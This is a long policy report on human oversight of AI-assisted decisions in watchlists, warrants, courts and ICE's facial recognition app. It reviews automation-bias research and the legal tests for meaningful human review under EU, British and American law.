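| EU sanctions | The Council, then the EU courts | A statement of reasons and access to the file, except secret evidence | Individual judgments |
| UN ISIL and Al-Qaida list | An independent Ombudsperson, then the committee | A summary of the case and a chance to answer it | 111 petitions accepted by September 2024; most of those decided succeeded |

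A lawsuit can lead to someone's removal from the list even without a judgment. When someone who has applied to the redress programme also sues, the screening centre asks the agencies involved to send any new information within ten days, and may remove the person as a result. This is sensible, but it means that someone who can afford a lawyer may get a faster review than someone who can't. In its confidential March 2025 report, GAO made 24 recommendations, several of them for time limits on redress. By that August the agencies had completed only one.

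The Treasury's figures are hard to compare with those for travellers because the Treasury removes names when foreign policy changes, as well as when people die, change their conduct or win a petition. In June 2025 it took 518 names off its list in one day because President Trump had ended the Syria sanctions programme. A petitioner usually has to persuade the office that made the listing, since American judges defer heavily to the government on national security. In the EU a court decides independently, but if the Council loses, it can list the same person again for different reasons.

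The Security Council created the Ombudsperson's office in 2009, largely because of cases like *Kadi*. European courts were then threatening to stop enforcing the UN list. The Ombudsperson gathers information from governments for at least four months, interviews the petitioner and assesses whether the listing now has a reasonable and credible basis. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove a name takes effect after 60 days unless all 15 committee members agree to keep it or one refers the matter to the full Security Council. This consensus rule makes removal easier, unlike those in most international bodies.

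That rule probably helps explain why petitioners succeed so often, although strong cases are also more likely to reach the office. Governments can still refuse to share their intelligence, and the office covers only the Islamic State and Al-Qaida list. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2024) reported no new petitions since its previous report, but the route is still in use. In June 2025, the sanctions committee removed one entry after an Ombudsperson's report (UN Security Council, *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry*, 2025).

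When a name comes off a list, every bank and border agency that copied it has to delete it. Anwar and Klonowska warn that linking databases makes this harder because it obscures where a piece of information came from. In France, the authorities keep a person's data for five years after closing the file. A bank that updates its list overnight may release a customer's money the next day. But if a program has already used the listing to raise the customer's risk score, deleting the name may leave the score unchanged.

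## How do AI recommendations change what people decide?

The analyst who opened Ellen Brandt's file found a name and a score of 0.87 already on her screen. People make different mistakes when they check an answer than when they find one themselves. They accept wrong answers, overlook problems the software didn't flag, and sometimes dismiss correct answers. Researchers have measured these mistakes mostly in students, online volunteers and doctors, and much less often in people who sign warrants or listings.

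### Following wrong advice

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task. Half of them had a computer aid that monitored the gauges and recommended actions. The researchers told these students that the gauges were always right but the aid was not. When the aid recommended something the gauges contradicted, these students still followed the aid about 65% of the time.

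Professional experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI recommendations. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists gave the right grade 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, the figure fell from 80% to 20%.

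In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, the largest experiment on a security task, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom. Each person had seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then recommended an answer, which the researchers had made right or wrong at random, and the person could revise their decision. People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice.

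Willingness to switch to the AI's answer depended on how much people knew about AI. The estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. However, their figures count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so they measure willingness to take the AI's advice, whether or not it was correct.

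In a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%. Those rates include rounds in which the advice was right and so could not mislead anyone. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

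Military training may explain the difference, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but their study can't prove it. The cadets were already better at recognising aircraft, scoring 77% in practice against the public's 52%. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI. But the public had answered in 2022, before ChatGPT was widely known, and the cadets in 2025. Describing the adviser as extensively tested also made the cadets more willing to change their answers, but it had almost no effect on the young members of the public.

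### Missing what the machine did not flag

People can also take the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong. In Skitka's experiment, the aid sometimes failed to report an event that was visible on the gauges. Students with the aid responded correctly to 59% of these events, compared with 97% for students without it. Psychologists call missing an event that the aid didn't report an *omission error*, and following a wrong recommendation a *commission error*. Kahn and colleagues could measure only commission errors, because their participants could correct an answer only if they received advice.

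Omission errors may matter more for warrants and listings. A judge who sees three highlighted problems in an affidavit may assume that the other paragraphs are fine. Carefully checking each highlight would not reveal a fourth problem elsewhere in the document.

Rare problems are harder to notice even without a computer's advice. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to an airport baggage search. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Software that removes most bad applications before they reach a signer could have a similar effect, because the signer would see so few that they would stop expecting any.

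An accurate tool can therefore make its user worse at checking its output. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera (2016), which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A tool's good record is not evidence that its user would notice its next mistake.

### Starting from a score

A number can influence a decision even when the decision-maker knows it is meaningless, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*. Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack (2006) asked German legal professionals to roll dice to produce a prosecutor's sentencing demand in a shoplifting case. The researchers had loaded the dice to total either three or nine. Participants who rolled three gave an average sentence of about five months, and those who rolled nine gave about eight.

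Judges relied on anchors, such as a prosecutor's recommendation, long before they had risk scores. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on how judges decide bail, sentences and parole. It cites a 1975 study in which judges claimed to weigh many factors when setting bail but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. An AI score might replace one anchor with another, and the new one could be more accurate.

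Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019) asked 554 online workers to predict whether defendants would reoffend or miss court. Those who saw an algorithm's risk score made better predictions than those who didn't, but worse ones than the algorithm alone, because they didn't always follow its advice when it would have helped. The score also affected predictions about high-risk Black and white defendants differently.

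Risk scores can also affect the sentences judges give in real cases. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes research on more than 50,000 convictions for drugs, fraud and larceny in Virginia, where software scored offenders and recommended alternatives to prison for those at low risk. Judges who used it gave markedly less jail time, but they also appeared to treat Black offenders more harshly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite separate research in Virginia that found the recommendations became less influential over time.

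### When the machine chooses the evidence

A judge who sees a risk score can usually read the rest of the file too, but a summary may be all that the judge reads. Omissions from a summary are therefore harder to detect. Brandt's magistrate, for example, had no way to look at the four other men with similar names. Most experiments don't test for such omissions, because participants can see the evidence they need to answer correctly. A cadet who distrusted the AI could look at the aircraft again.

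A court tool in Los Angeles shows how little of a case file AI may select for a reviewer. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes software built to help staff check debt cases in which the defendant never responded. A typical case file has about 55 pages. To answer each question, the software retrieves the four or ten pages that seem most relevant and extracts quotations from them. A reviewer who read only those pages would see less than a fifth of the file for each question. However, reviewers could open the originals, and the researchers rarely saw the software miss relevant pages in the 20 cases they used to develop it.

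Worledge and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment with 206 law students, by Aileen Nielsen and others, that compared AI summaries of legal complaints with AI highlighting of the original text. Highlighting cut the students' time by 30% with no measured loss of quality. Summaries alone saved no time and did not improve the work.

### Drafts that read well

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that language models pose a particular risk because an answer can be partly right and still sound entirely convincing, especially to someone who already agrees with it. In an affidavit, nine accurate paragraphs about dates and addresses may likewise make a reader more willing to believe the tenth, which contains the only evidence of a crime.

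An AI-written draft could also change what its supposed author remembers. Samantha Chan and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a video of a robbery, then had some of them answer misleading questions from a chatbot that also reinforced wrong answers. These people formed more than three times as many false memories as people who received no such questions. This gives some support to Ferguson's concern that officers could mistake an AI-written sentence for a memory. But the researchers designed their chatbot to mislead, whereas police drafting tools work from a recording.

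Giving people more AI-written text does not always make them trust an AI recommendation more. *From Text to Trust* (2025) describes an experiment in which some participants saw a language model's analysis alongside another AI model's recommendation. The analysis did not significantly change their accuracy or how much they relied on the recommendation.

### More cases and less practice

Court attorneys in Los Angeles have an average of about four minutes to check more than a dozen legal requirements in each debt case, close to the Utah judges' median of three minutes for a warrant. With so little time, people can start using recommendations to get through the queue. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes human judgement as a finite resource. The argument is philosophical, but it points to a practical choice. When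 software saves an hour, managers can give signers more time for difficult cases or give them more cases.

The largest trial of a language model in courts suggests that much of the benefit may be that courts handle more cases. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (*Courts of Tomorrow*, 2026) randomly divided 1,559 Pakistani trial judges into three groups. The first received an assistant called JudgeGPT and training designed for it, the second received JudgeGPT and general training, and the third received only general training. In a district with the median share of judges in the first group, courts resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%.

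Mehmood and colleagues found no sign that the quality of the judges' work suffered. Appeals fell slightly, and measures of the judges' writing improved slightly. But an appeal reveals a mistake only if the losing party notices it and can afford to challenge it, and the target of a secret warrant is in no position to notice or challenge a mistake. The judges mainly used the assistant for legal research and drafting, and those with specific training asked it fewer open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to verify. The trial is therefore better evidence about judges' productivity than about whether they would catch a bad application.

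Ian Adams and colleagues (2024) found in a randomised trial of 85 officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, that AI drafting did not make report writing faster. If the same is true elsewhere, drafting software alone won't greatly increase the number of warrant applications courts receive. The trial did not measure whether officers corrected false sentences.

Long use of a tool may also weaken the skills needed to check it. The clearest evidence comes from medicine, where Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without AI, the doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so differences in patients or workload could explain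 part of the fall.

There appears to be no comparable study of judges, police or intelligence analysts. The same thing could happen to them, since an officer who learns to write affidavits by editing drafts gets little practice in deciding which facts a judge needs. An analyst who always starts from the best match may never learn how common near matches are. Officials who worked without AI for years may check its output well at first, but their successors won't have had the same practice.

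### Who takes the blame?

A signer who overrules a correct warning leaves a record of having ignored it, whereas one who accepts a wrong warning can say that everyone relied on the same system. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) tested part of this difference by asking 2,000 American adults to act as jurors in a case about a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. When an AI system had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care gave the doctor no similar protection.

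How much a signer risks by making a wrong decision depends on the job. Watchlist reviewers and bank compliance officers have more to fear from missing a real threat than from reporting a harmless person, so they have the strongest reason to agree with software that flags someone. American magistrates risk less because they are immune from damages. An anxious judge might follow software's advice to refuse a warrant as readily as its advice to grant one. Signers are under pressure to choose whichever decision is easier to defend, which is often the one the software recommended.

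### Rejecting good advice

People can also trust machines too little, which researchers call *algorithm aversion*. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

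Kahn and colleagues counted rejections of good advice in 44.4% of rounds for cadets and 45.1% for the public, far more than acceptances of bad advice. These figures probably overstate how often people rejected good advice. Each cadet faced five easy rounds, and an AI system gave advice in about four rounds out of nine, so there were roughly 520 easy rounds with AI advice across all cadets. The researchers analysed 516, so they seem to have included rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet whose correct answer was confirmed by the AI would have had no reason to switch, but would still count as rejecting good advice.

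Evidence from American bail courts is stronger. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang compared judges' decisions with an algorithm's recommendations and found that about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, while the other 10% did better. Overruling a machine can therefore show independence without showing good judgement. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that the more successful judges seem to have used relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances, while some of the others gave too much weight to an out-of-state address.

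Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) also did not find the expected deference to algorithms. In three experiments in the Netherlands, two with members of the public and the last with 1,345 civil servants, people were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than a human expert's. The last experiment took place soon after a scandal over an algorithm that Dutch authorities had used to select families for childcare benefit checks, which may have made the civil servants more wary, but the two earlier experiments had the same result.

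In the first randomised field trial of a bail algorithm, covering 1,891 cases, the court followed the recommendation about 70% of the time. Seeing the recommendation did not significantly change the rate of mistaken decisions. Harvard Gazette's *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) adds that the results concern a single judge and that the algorithm alone did worse than the judge. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the wider research that judges have not over-relied on risk scores.

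### When people and AI do better together

A person and a machine can correct each other only if they make different mistakes and the person can tell which of them is right. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI at the task, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. If AI keeps improving, human review may more often reduce accuracy, unless the reviewer has information that the software lacks.

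The Los Angeles experiment is one of the more encouraging results. Its task resembles warrant review because an official checks one side's documents against a list of legal requirements while the other side is absent. Worledge and colleagues first examined 188 cases that the court had already granted. Of these, 4% had major defects that should have prevented any judgment, another 10% should have led to a smaller award, and 32% needed corrections before judgment.

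The researchers then trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to review 12 cases each, with or without the AI tool. Students with the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average across the requirements and took 25.9% less time. On one requirement, proving the balance when the original lender wrote off the debt, students alone were right 86% of the time, the tool alone 94%, and students with the tool 95%. The small difference between the last two results was not statistically significant, so much of the improvement may have come from the tool.

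There is much less evidence about serious defects. Each group made 11 reviews in which a defect should have blocked judgment. Students without the tool refused judgment in eight, and students with it refused in nine. The difference was larger for defects that called for a smaller award. Students caught 11 of 18 without the tool and 17 with it. Students with the tool caught one fewer defect in the debtor's address, which was another requirement. Students with the tool corrected most of its mistakes, but accepted some that unaided students had avoided.

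The experiment may have exaggerated the tool's benefit because the website marked any requirement a student hadn't finished within ten minutes as satisfied. A slower student without the tool could therefore seem to have approved a defect they never reached. Real signers also run out of time, but that is a different failure from misjudging what they have read.

### Mobile Fortify

In spring 2025 the Department of Homeland Security introduced Mobile Fortify, a phone app that lets immigration officers photograph someone's face and search for a match. The app searches about 200 million images, according to 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*. The officer can then see the matched person's name, date of birth and nationality, and whether an immigration judge has ordered their deportation. An officer who treats a resemblance as an identification may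 therefore attribute someone else's deportation order to the person in front of them.

Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had described an app's apparent match as a "definitive" determination of someone's status. In a statement quoted by Common Dreams, he added that an officer "may ignore evidence of American citizenship—including a birth certificate" if the app indicates that the person is an alien. Thompson was relaying what officials had told lawmakers, not quoting a written order.

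Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which developed the app, is more cautious. According to EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025), CBP does not treat facial recognition as definitive and checks identity documents when there is a problem with a match. WIRED reported that the app can't verify identity at all (reposted in beSpacific's *ICE and CBP's Face-Recognition App Can't Actually Verify Who People Are*). It can find a similar face, but somebody still has to establish that both photographs show the same person.

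During a raid in Oregon in 2025, officers scanned a detained woman's face twice with ICE's facial recognition app, which returned two different wrong names. 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* bases this account on a CBP official's testimony. Because the names differed, at least one had to be wrong, so an officer had a reason to doubt the app even without seeing her documents. An officer who scanned her only once would not have had that reason.

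Officers do not always accept the first result. In January 2026, officers surrounded the car of Abdikafi Abdurahman Abdullahi, a US citizen who was waiting for passengers near Minneapolis airport. He refused to show identification. Mother Jones' *A knock on the window and a glimpse of America’s surveillance future* (2026) reports that, by his account, the app returned a profile for someone called Ali. The officers tried another scan, failed to identify him and left. A crowd was filming by then, so this encounter may not be typical.

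Illinois and Chicago sued the department over the app that month. They argued that officers had taken a technology built for border crossings onto city streets without its safeguards, such as a citizen's right to prove their identity with documents instead, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet*. In the lawsuit, they put the number of uses at more than 100,000, according to tportal's *Aplikacija izazvala pobunu*, a Croatian article that draws on the *Guardian*. The department replies that the app uses a high matching threshold, searches only limited immigration databases and does not violate constitutional rights.

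The department had not published an error rate when Mother Jones reported on the app in March. If one scan in 1,000 returned the wrong person, 100,000 scans would produce 100 wrong identifications. Having an officer compare the faces might not prevent many of these errors. David White and colleagues (2015) tested people on candidate lists from a system that screened Australian passport applications. Participants made mistakes on more than half of the searches for adult faces, and passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Specialist examiners did 20 percentage points better.

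An officer who follows a "definitive" match may not have automation bias in the usual sense. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an organisation's procedures tell staff to trust AI more than its accuracy justifies, the fault lies with senior officials, not the individual operator. The officer who dismissed Jason Killinger's driving licence in Reno later conceded that the arrest was a mistake, but the rule Thompson described would permit an officer to ignore a birth certificate.

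### Do laboratory results apply to sworn officials?

The experiments with aircraft differ greatly from a warrant decision. Participants had ten seconds or less to answer a question with two possible answers, and no suspect was involved. The cadets' reward was a bonus worth 0.1% of their course marks. A magistrate has more time, at least in principle, and takes an oath. These differences could make officials more careful than the people in the experiments.

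Other differences could make officials less careful than the participants in these experiments. In the aircraft experiments, the advice was wrong about half the time, which gave participants a reason to distrust it, although they received no feedback after the practice rounds. An official may see hundreds of sound recommendations before an unsound one. Magistrates rarely learn what their warrants produced, so they might keep trusting even a bad tool. Participants also know that researchers are testing them, whereas a judge at two in the morning may assume that nobody will check the decision.

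Los Angeles offers a rare chance to compare an experiment with a working court. In the experiment, students without AI rejected eight of the 11 cases they should have rejected. In a sample of 92 real requests, the court rejected none on the grounds that Worledge and colleagues examined, although six had major defects. The students had a checklist, fresh training, and ten minutes for each case, compared with about four at the court. The court's staff had more experience, but it did not make up for the difference in working conditions.

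The bail research also leaves open how AI drafts affect decisions on warrants. A bail judge can question the defendant or a lawyer, and the risk score is usually a small part of the case. A judge reading an AI-drafted affidavit has no separate account to compare with it, so a judge who is sceptical of risk scores could still miss what a draft leaves out. The Los Angeles study is probably a better guide to warrants than the bail studies, although its reviewers had the full case files and its tool ran on GPT-4.1, which newer models have surpassed.

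### A weaker signer and fewer mistakes

Suppose a court receives 1,000 warrant applications a year, of which 50 are unsound. A careful signer working without AI catches 60% of the unsound ones and approves the other 20. A signer who has come to rely on AI software catches only 30% and approves 35. But if the software also helps officers correct or withdraw weak applications, so that only 20 unsound ones reach the court, the second signer approves 14, fewer than the careful signer did without AI.

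| Who signs | Unsound applications received | Share caught | Unsound warrants issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful signer, no AI | 50 | 60% | 20 |
| Weaker signer, no AI | 50 | 30% | 35 |
| Weaker signer, with AI | 20 | 30% | 14 |
| Careful signer, with AI | 20 | 60% | 8 |
| Signer who reads nothing, with AI | 20 | 0% | 20 |

Total errors fell from 20 to 14 because the software removed 30 unsound applications, which more than made up for the signer's loss of attention. This benefits the people whose homes police would otherwise have searched. But a careful signer with the same software would have let only eight unsound applications through. A court that looked only at its totals would see an improvement and might never ask about the six errors that a careful signer would have caught.

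The improvement also depends on the number of applications. If easier drafting doubled the number to 2,000 and the same proportion were unsound, 40 would reach the court and the weaker signer would let 28 through. The remaining mistakes may be harder to find, since software corrects clerical errors more easily than it detects missing facts.

The last row of the table shows why the number of errors can't establish whether a person decided. A signer who approves everything unread lets 20 unsound warrants through, as many as the careful signer did before AI arrived, even though the careful signer considered 1,000 applications. A low error rate can't satisfy the rule in *Morgan* that the official who decides must consider the evidence.

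Members of the public may not distinguish minimal human review from thorough review. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people in two experiments to assess sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants considered decisions by an algorithm less fair than decisions by a human judge. Having a human review the algorithm's recommendation removed that gap overall, even when the review was minimal, but only partly removed it among Black liberals. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed automated process seem legitimate.

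Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that research on human oversight focuses too much on the person using the system and too little on the person affected by it. The same criticism applies to the table. If Brandt's warrant were one of the 14, she could fairly complain that nobody had considered her case, even though the court had made six fewer mistakes than the year before.

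## What do the rules on human oversight require?

Under European data protection law, a decision counts as automated if the person who signs it has no real influence over it, and the organisation can't rely on having had a human involved. This test is older than today's language models, but for now it matters more than the EU's newer AI Act, because most of the Act's human oversight duties do not apply yet. British law has a similar test with weaker consequences, and American federal law has no general equivalent.

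### When a signature does not count

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation may make them only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. The law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the EU's Court of Justice reads this as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected does not invoke it. It therefore also helps people who never learn that software assessed them.

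Police and prosecutors come under a separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016. It requires EU countries to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. A country can make exceptions by law, but it must at least give the person a right to human intervention. A police force could therefore use an automated watchlist only if parliament authorised it.

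Under guidelines that European regulators adopted in 2018, a decision falls outside these rules only if a human reviewer has the authority and competence to change it. The reviewer should also consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the software's output without influencing the result doesn't count. If a single click from an employee were enough, almost any process could escape the rules. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Dutch data protection authority, likewise equates a solely automated decision with one that lacks meaningful human intervention.

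An Amsterdam appeal court applied the test in 2023 to drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software flagged signs of fraud. Uber argued that employees on its risk team had made the decisions, but the court found their role little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what they knew or how qualified they were. The ruling sensibly puts the burden of proof on Uber, since a driver can't know what happened inside its risk team. The target of a secret investigation knows even less, but will rarely be able to bring a case.

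### SCHUFA and the score that decides

Sometimes the software and the signer belong to different organisations. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a lender refused one applicant a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

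The EU Court of Justice rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the *SCHUFA* judgment. It held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The law firm TLT notes that a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The court was also concerned that if only the lender had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed the applicant the fuller explanation that the GDPR requires for automated decisions, and the lender usually would not know enough to give one.

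In *SCHUFA*, the court treated an output as a decision, which protected the applicant because legal duties then applied. The result was the opposite in *Pintarich*, where an Australian court found that a computer-generated letter was not a decision because no one had reached a conclusion.

The judgment's reach is uncertain. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the least clear of the rule's three conditions was whether a score could be a decision at all, and the court relied on the German judge's description of how lenders behaved. The court did not set a percentage at which reliance counts as strong. The passenger matches in *Ligue des droits humains* probably would not qualify, since reviewers discarded about four in five of them. A face match would be much more likely to qualify if detectives nearly always followed it with an arrest.

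*SCHUFA* also concerned the GDPR, not the police directive. The two laws use nearly the same words, so courts may well interpret them the same way. But a match usually leads to an investigation first, and a police force could argue that officers made the decision during that investigation. The argument would be convincing if officers often cleared people at that stage, but weak if they only gathered documents for the arrest.

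### The British test

Parliament put the phrase *meaningful human involvement* into British law in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is based solely on automated processing if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by *profiling*, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. The main provisions took effect in February 2026.

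The Act does not specify how long a reviewer must spend or what they must read. It lets ministers make regulations on when human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. A minister could use that power to rule out token approval, or to declare a particular quick sign-off sufficient.

Failing the test has milder consequences than in the EU. British organisations may now make most significant decisions by software alone if they tell the person, let them comment on and contest the decision, and offer human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, which includes biometric data used to identify someone. A police force that wanted to act on a face match without human involvement would generally need the person's explicit consent or legal authority.

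Police can withhold the usual safeguards where applying them would, for example, prejudice an investigation or national security. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. This is a useful protection for someone who can't be told about a decision, but it comes after the decision has taken effect.

Both systems give organisations a reason to keep a token signer. An organisation that admits to automating a decision must give the person affected information and a way to contest it, but if it pays somebody to click "approve", it can claim to have neither duty. The person affected rarely has the evidence to disprove this claim, and a regulator would have to inspect the process to check it.

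### An official who approves every recommendation

Suppose that in one month a border official reviews 500 software recommendations to refuse people entry and approves them all. Under the EU and British tests, that record suggests the decisions were automated but doesn't prove it, because the software may have been right every time. Britain's Judicial Commissioners also refuse very few applications, and that alone doesn't make their review automated.

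The record is more informative if somebody knows how often the software is wrong. If ten of the 500 recommendations were mistaken and the official had an even chance of catching each one, the chance of missing all ten would be about one in 1,000. If only one was mistaken, the chance of missing it would be one in two. An agency therefore has to recheck a sample of cases independently before it can interpret an approval rate.

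It also has to look at what the official could do. If her screen showed only a name and a score, she had no basis for disagreeing, and her approval was probably not a real check, even if all 500 people should have been refused entry. If she opened the files, asked questions about 60 of them and was satisfied with the answers, she influenced the process even though she approved all 500. Time matters too, since 500 cases in one afternoon would leave less than 30 seconds for each.

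Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, offer a more formal way to classify her role. They use computability theory, the mathematical study of what machines can compute, and treat the person as an outside source that a program consults. In *trivial monitoring*, the person can only stop the program. In *endpoint action*, the program consults the person once, at the end, and the person's answer is the result. In *involved interaction*, the program and the person pass the work back and forth. A driver who can only accept or ignore a suggested route is monitoring, one who picks from several routes is acting at the endpoint, and one who answers questions about the purpose of the trip is involved.

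The border official fits the first category, and so does a magistrate who can only sign or refuse a warrant. "Trivial" is a misleading word for the magistrate's power, because a refusal keeps police out of someone's home. But the classification does identify a weakness, since a signer who can't ask for more information can stop a bad application but can't discover what it omits. British commissioners, who can send an application back with questions, are closer to involved interaction.

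Chiodo and colleagues favour greater human involvement because it gives people more chances to notice problems. They also find that repeated exchanges make it harder to work out afterwards who was responsible for what. The law's all-or-nothing test does not account for these differences in involvement. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) points out that many risks are similar whether a decision is fully or partly automated, because people may follow the computer blindly.

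The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has turned the general test into specific questions. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) asks whether reviewers have a maximum workload per shift, whether their job description states that they may override the system, and whether the institution records how often they do. It suggests that more than one person should independently review decisions with legal effects. It also recommends planting false cases to test reviewers' attention and regularly having reviewers decide cases without the software.

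The checklist is a self-assessment tool for EU bodies and does not bind national police. It also contains a warning for agencies that rely on a human signer to make up for a system's faults. The EDPS considers a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly unfit for use until it is fixed. That standard is right for a system meant to make accurate decisions, but too strict for a search tool that deliberately returns many possible matches so that people can reject the wrong ones.

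### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates the system as well as the decision. Its main rules on oversight apply to *high-risk* systems, a category that includes many uses in policing, migration, border control and the courts. Article 14 requires *providers*, the companies or agencies that develop such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, an overseer must be able to:

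- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system.

Article 26, as set out in the European Commission's *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. Together the two articles cover most of what a signer needs, except time. An agency could argue that a trained official with an override button satisfies the law even with 200 cases in the queue. A court could rule that "necessary support" includes a manageable workload, but the Act does not expressly require one.

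Laux and Ruschemeier (2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*) believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They criticise it for expressly placing the duty to make overseers aware of the bias only on providers, although deployers control several of its causes, such as workload and the working environment. They argue that deployers should share the duty. This is a plausible reading of Article 26, but no court has confirmed it.

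Awareness is also a weak remedy. The experiments on automation bias give little reason to expect a warning in the manual to change much, though a provider might think that adding one was enough. The students in Linda Skitka's flying task had been warned, and most still followed the computer's wrong advice. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act should require measures that actually reduce the bias. They acknowledge the opposite danger, that providers might encourage overseers to reject sound advice.

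Enforcement would be difficult on either reading. One bad approval rarely proves that a reviewer trusted the machine too much, because careful reviewers also make mistakes. Proving a pattern requires many decisions and some way of knowing which were wrong, but legal decisions often have no independent right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the timestamps on decisions for signs of inattention.

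Deployers must keep a system's automatic logs, including those timestamps, for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. In Detroit, about ten months passed between the face search that produced Robert Williams's name and his arrest. A police force that kept logs for only the minimum period could have deleted them before he knew there was anything to challenge.

### Two reviewers for a face match, with exceptions

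The Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. But VDE, a German engineering association, notes an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. These are the fields where a wrong match is most likely to lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

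The exception applies only if a law supports it. An exception is reasonable in an emergency, such as a search for a kidnapped child, when finding a second trained examiner might take too long. It is harder to justify for an arrest warrant that police seek months after a shoplifting. Two reviewers help only if they work independently. They also need training, since even experienced passport officers did badly in David White's study, and a second untrained reviewer could easily repeat the first one's mistake.

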